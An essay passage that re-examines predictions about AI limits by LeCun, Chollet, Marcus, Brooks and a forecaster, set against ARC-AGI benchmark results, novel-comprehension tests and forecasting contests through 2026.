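In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the interviewer Lex Fridman that nobody could make a machine intelligent by training it purely on text. His example was that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" was "never going to learn about this" because the information was "not present in any text".

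LeCun's "never" applied only to machines trained purely on text. He expected other machines to learn such things and was working on them. His claim is therefore "not by this method" rather than "not ever", and his reason is that the data lacks something.

Douglas Lenat had given the same reason for entering common sense into Cyc by hand, that people rarely write it down. It fails in the same way, because a program can learn facts that its text only implies. Few people write that objects on a table move with it, but they do write that a waiter carried a tray across the room and served the drinks that were on it. To predict such stories well, a program has to keep track of the drinks moving with the tray. The programs that solved most of the Winograd schemas in 2019 had learned such facts from text.

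LeCun's example was easy to test. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a year after LeCun spoke, GPT-4 could easily do this sort of physical reasoning. GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the answer from the interview, because most of its training text was older. It may also have learned from pictures, which makes it an imperfect test of a claim about text alone. Still, its success and the Winograd result together are enough to overturn LeCun's claim about the table.

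LeCun later defended the broader claim with a calculation. A large language model of 2024 learned from about 10¹³ pieces of words, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 2 × 10⁷ bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

That is more than 50 times as much as the model received. But bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. By the same calculation, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns almost nothing. LeCun replied that repetition is useful because learning without labels depends on finding patterns. This is a fair point about learning from video, but it does not show that any particular fact is missing from text. The comparison also assumes that a machine has to learn about the world through the same channel as a child.

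LeCun's claim still holds for physical skill. The robots that tidied unfamiliar homes had learned from recordings of physical work, and nobody has taught a robot to do housework from text alone. A robot that learned housework that way would refute him, but few researchers have a reason to try building one, since the leading models now learn from images and sound as well. LeCun acted on his view when he left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build models that learn from video and other recordings of the physical world.

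His example also concerned the typical case, in which the object moves with the table. A model can have learned such a fact and still sometimes fail to use it, as many models did with the car wash.

### Chollet on problems nobody has seen before

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, designed a test called ARC in 2019 to measure how well a machine handles new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. People need no special knowledge to do this, and memorised answers don't help because every puzzle has a different rule.

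In June 2024 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that large language models were a "big interpolative memory", meaning that they answer by blending stored patterns. He argued that making them larger would give them more skills, but that "skill is not intelligence". He also said that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years, partly because language models were getting all the attention. ARC Prize, the foundation he started that year, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

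The claim about memory is of the "not by this method" kind, and the evidence at the time supported it. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, scored about 5% in 2024. Chollet expected success to come from combining neural networks with a search for short programs that fit the examples. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which could reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. Chollet promptly called this a surprising and important advance and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not.

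ARC Prize then published two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same kind of puzzle. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

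Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results*, Faisal and Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

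| Model (2026) | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects to crediting the model with the higher score. But the adapter contains no information about the games. It stops the model from forgetting what it has just worked out, a problem no human player has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The standard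 setup is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter is better for finding out what a model can do, so a low score in one setup is weak evidence of a limit.

GPT-6 Astra also met much of Chollet's demand for efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It was much less efficient in terms of money, since its best run cost about $19,000.

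The successful systems do resemble what Chollet recommended. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that is built on an open language model and runs without internet access. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it writes small programs, tests them on the examples and revises them. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tries a few moves at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Its weights did not change in response to the test games. Training data can include a general way of investigating new games, even though it cannot include their solutions.

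Chollet claimed that a language model answering from stored patterns would fail on new problems, and that claim still stands, at least for models like those of 2024. His belief that language models had led the field away from AGI has not held up, because the systems that now solve his tests are built around language models. Pixel Magazine reports that in September 2026 he said progress was twice as fast as he had forecast and moved his expected date for AGI earlier.

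In December 2024 he also wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI." That has not quite happened, since no model has solved every game in the standard setup. The scores are also averages over games that nobody designed to trick a particular model, so they are weak evidence about the worst case. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 to test whether models can invent new ideas. If ordinary people also find its tasks hard, it will not measure the gap he described.

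### Marcus on comprehension

In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not be able to do five things in 2029, but Musk did not accept. Two of the five, both about comprehension, were to watch a film and say accurately what was going on, and to read a novel and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations".

Marcus had given his reason two months earlier in the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that deep learning is good at rough results but untrustworthy in unusual cases, and that AI would need to combine it with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He was criticizing the method and did not say that machines could never understand a novel. The bet counts only a machine's answers, so the machine doesn't have to read as people do.

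The model also has the data it needs. When it reads a new novel, it has the whole text, and it can learn how people's motives work from everything else it has read. A fair test does need a new book, because a model can repeat what critics have written about a famous one. Marcus addressed this problem in a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The bet runs to the end of 2027 and requires the machine to follow a film it has not seen before, without help from reviews and without making anything up.

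The bet on 2029 has a date and a task, but no one can score it without a number for "reliably". If it means that 99 answers in 100 are right, a tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below 1%, because a model that was wrong 1% of the time would still get 300 in a row right about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Marzena Karpinska and colleagues (2024) built a suitable kind of test from 67 novels, most of them recent. They wrote 1,001 pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only slightly, and a model had to judge both correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. GPT-4o is now two and a half years old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. The method remains useful because it detects when a model gets the gist of a story but not the details.

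Marcus's latest position is more favourable to AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that it builds symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3. He says the key question is still how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus is partly right to feel vindicated. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan, which supports his view that explicit symbols help. But by all accounts a neural network learned to write those statements, and nobody has shown that OpenAI added a separate symbolic program of the kind he had long proposed. If a network that uses symbols counts as evidence for Marcus whether or not anyone built the symbols in, it is hard to say what result would count against him on this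 point.

Marcus's forecast that AI would hit a wall has fared badly. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus now suspects that models do best where a program can check the answer. That would explain their success in mathematics, and they could still fail with novels, where no program can check the answer. The two forecasts about comprehension stay open until 2029. They are much less safe than they looked in 2022, and are protected mostly because AI would have to succeed "reliably" to refute them.

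### Experts who rescore their own predictions

Marcus and Chollet revised their views in response to events, whereas the roboticist Rodney Brooks scheduled reviews of his in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that each development would happen no earlier than a certain year, by a certain year, or not in his lifetime. He did not expect a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo has since met that description or come close to it, depending on how strictly one reads "arbitrary". Because Brooks gave a year and described the service, readers can see that he was too cautious.

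de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also revisits the reason behind an earlier claim. In 2025 this professional forecaster had written that even the strongest language models were no match for top human forecasters when the questions were about politics and society. He thinks that was probably true then. His reason was that the models did not seem good at finding insights near the frontier of human knowledge, and he withdrew it once they began solving important open problems in mathematics.

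The results of a forecasting contest in summer 2026 support his view. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the margin was about 20 points. The professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.
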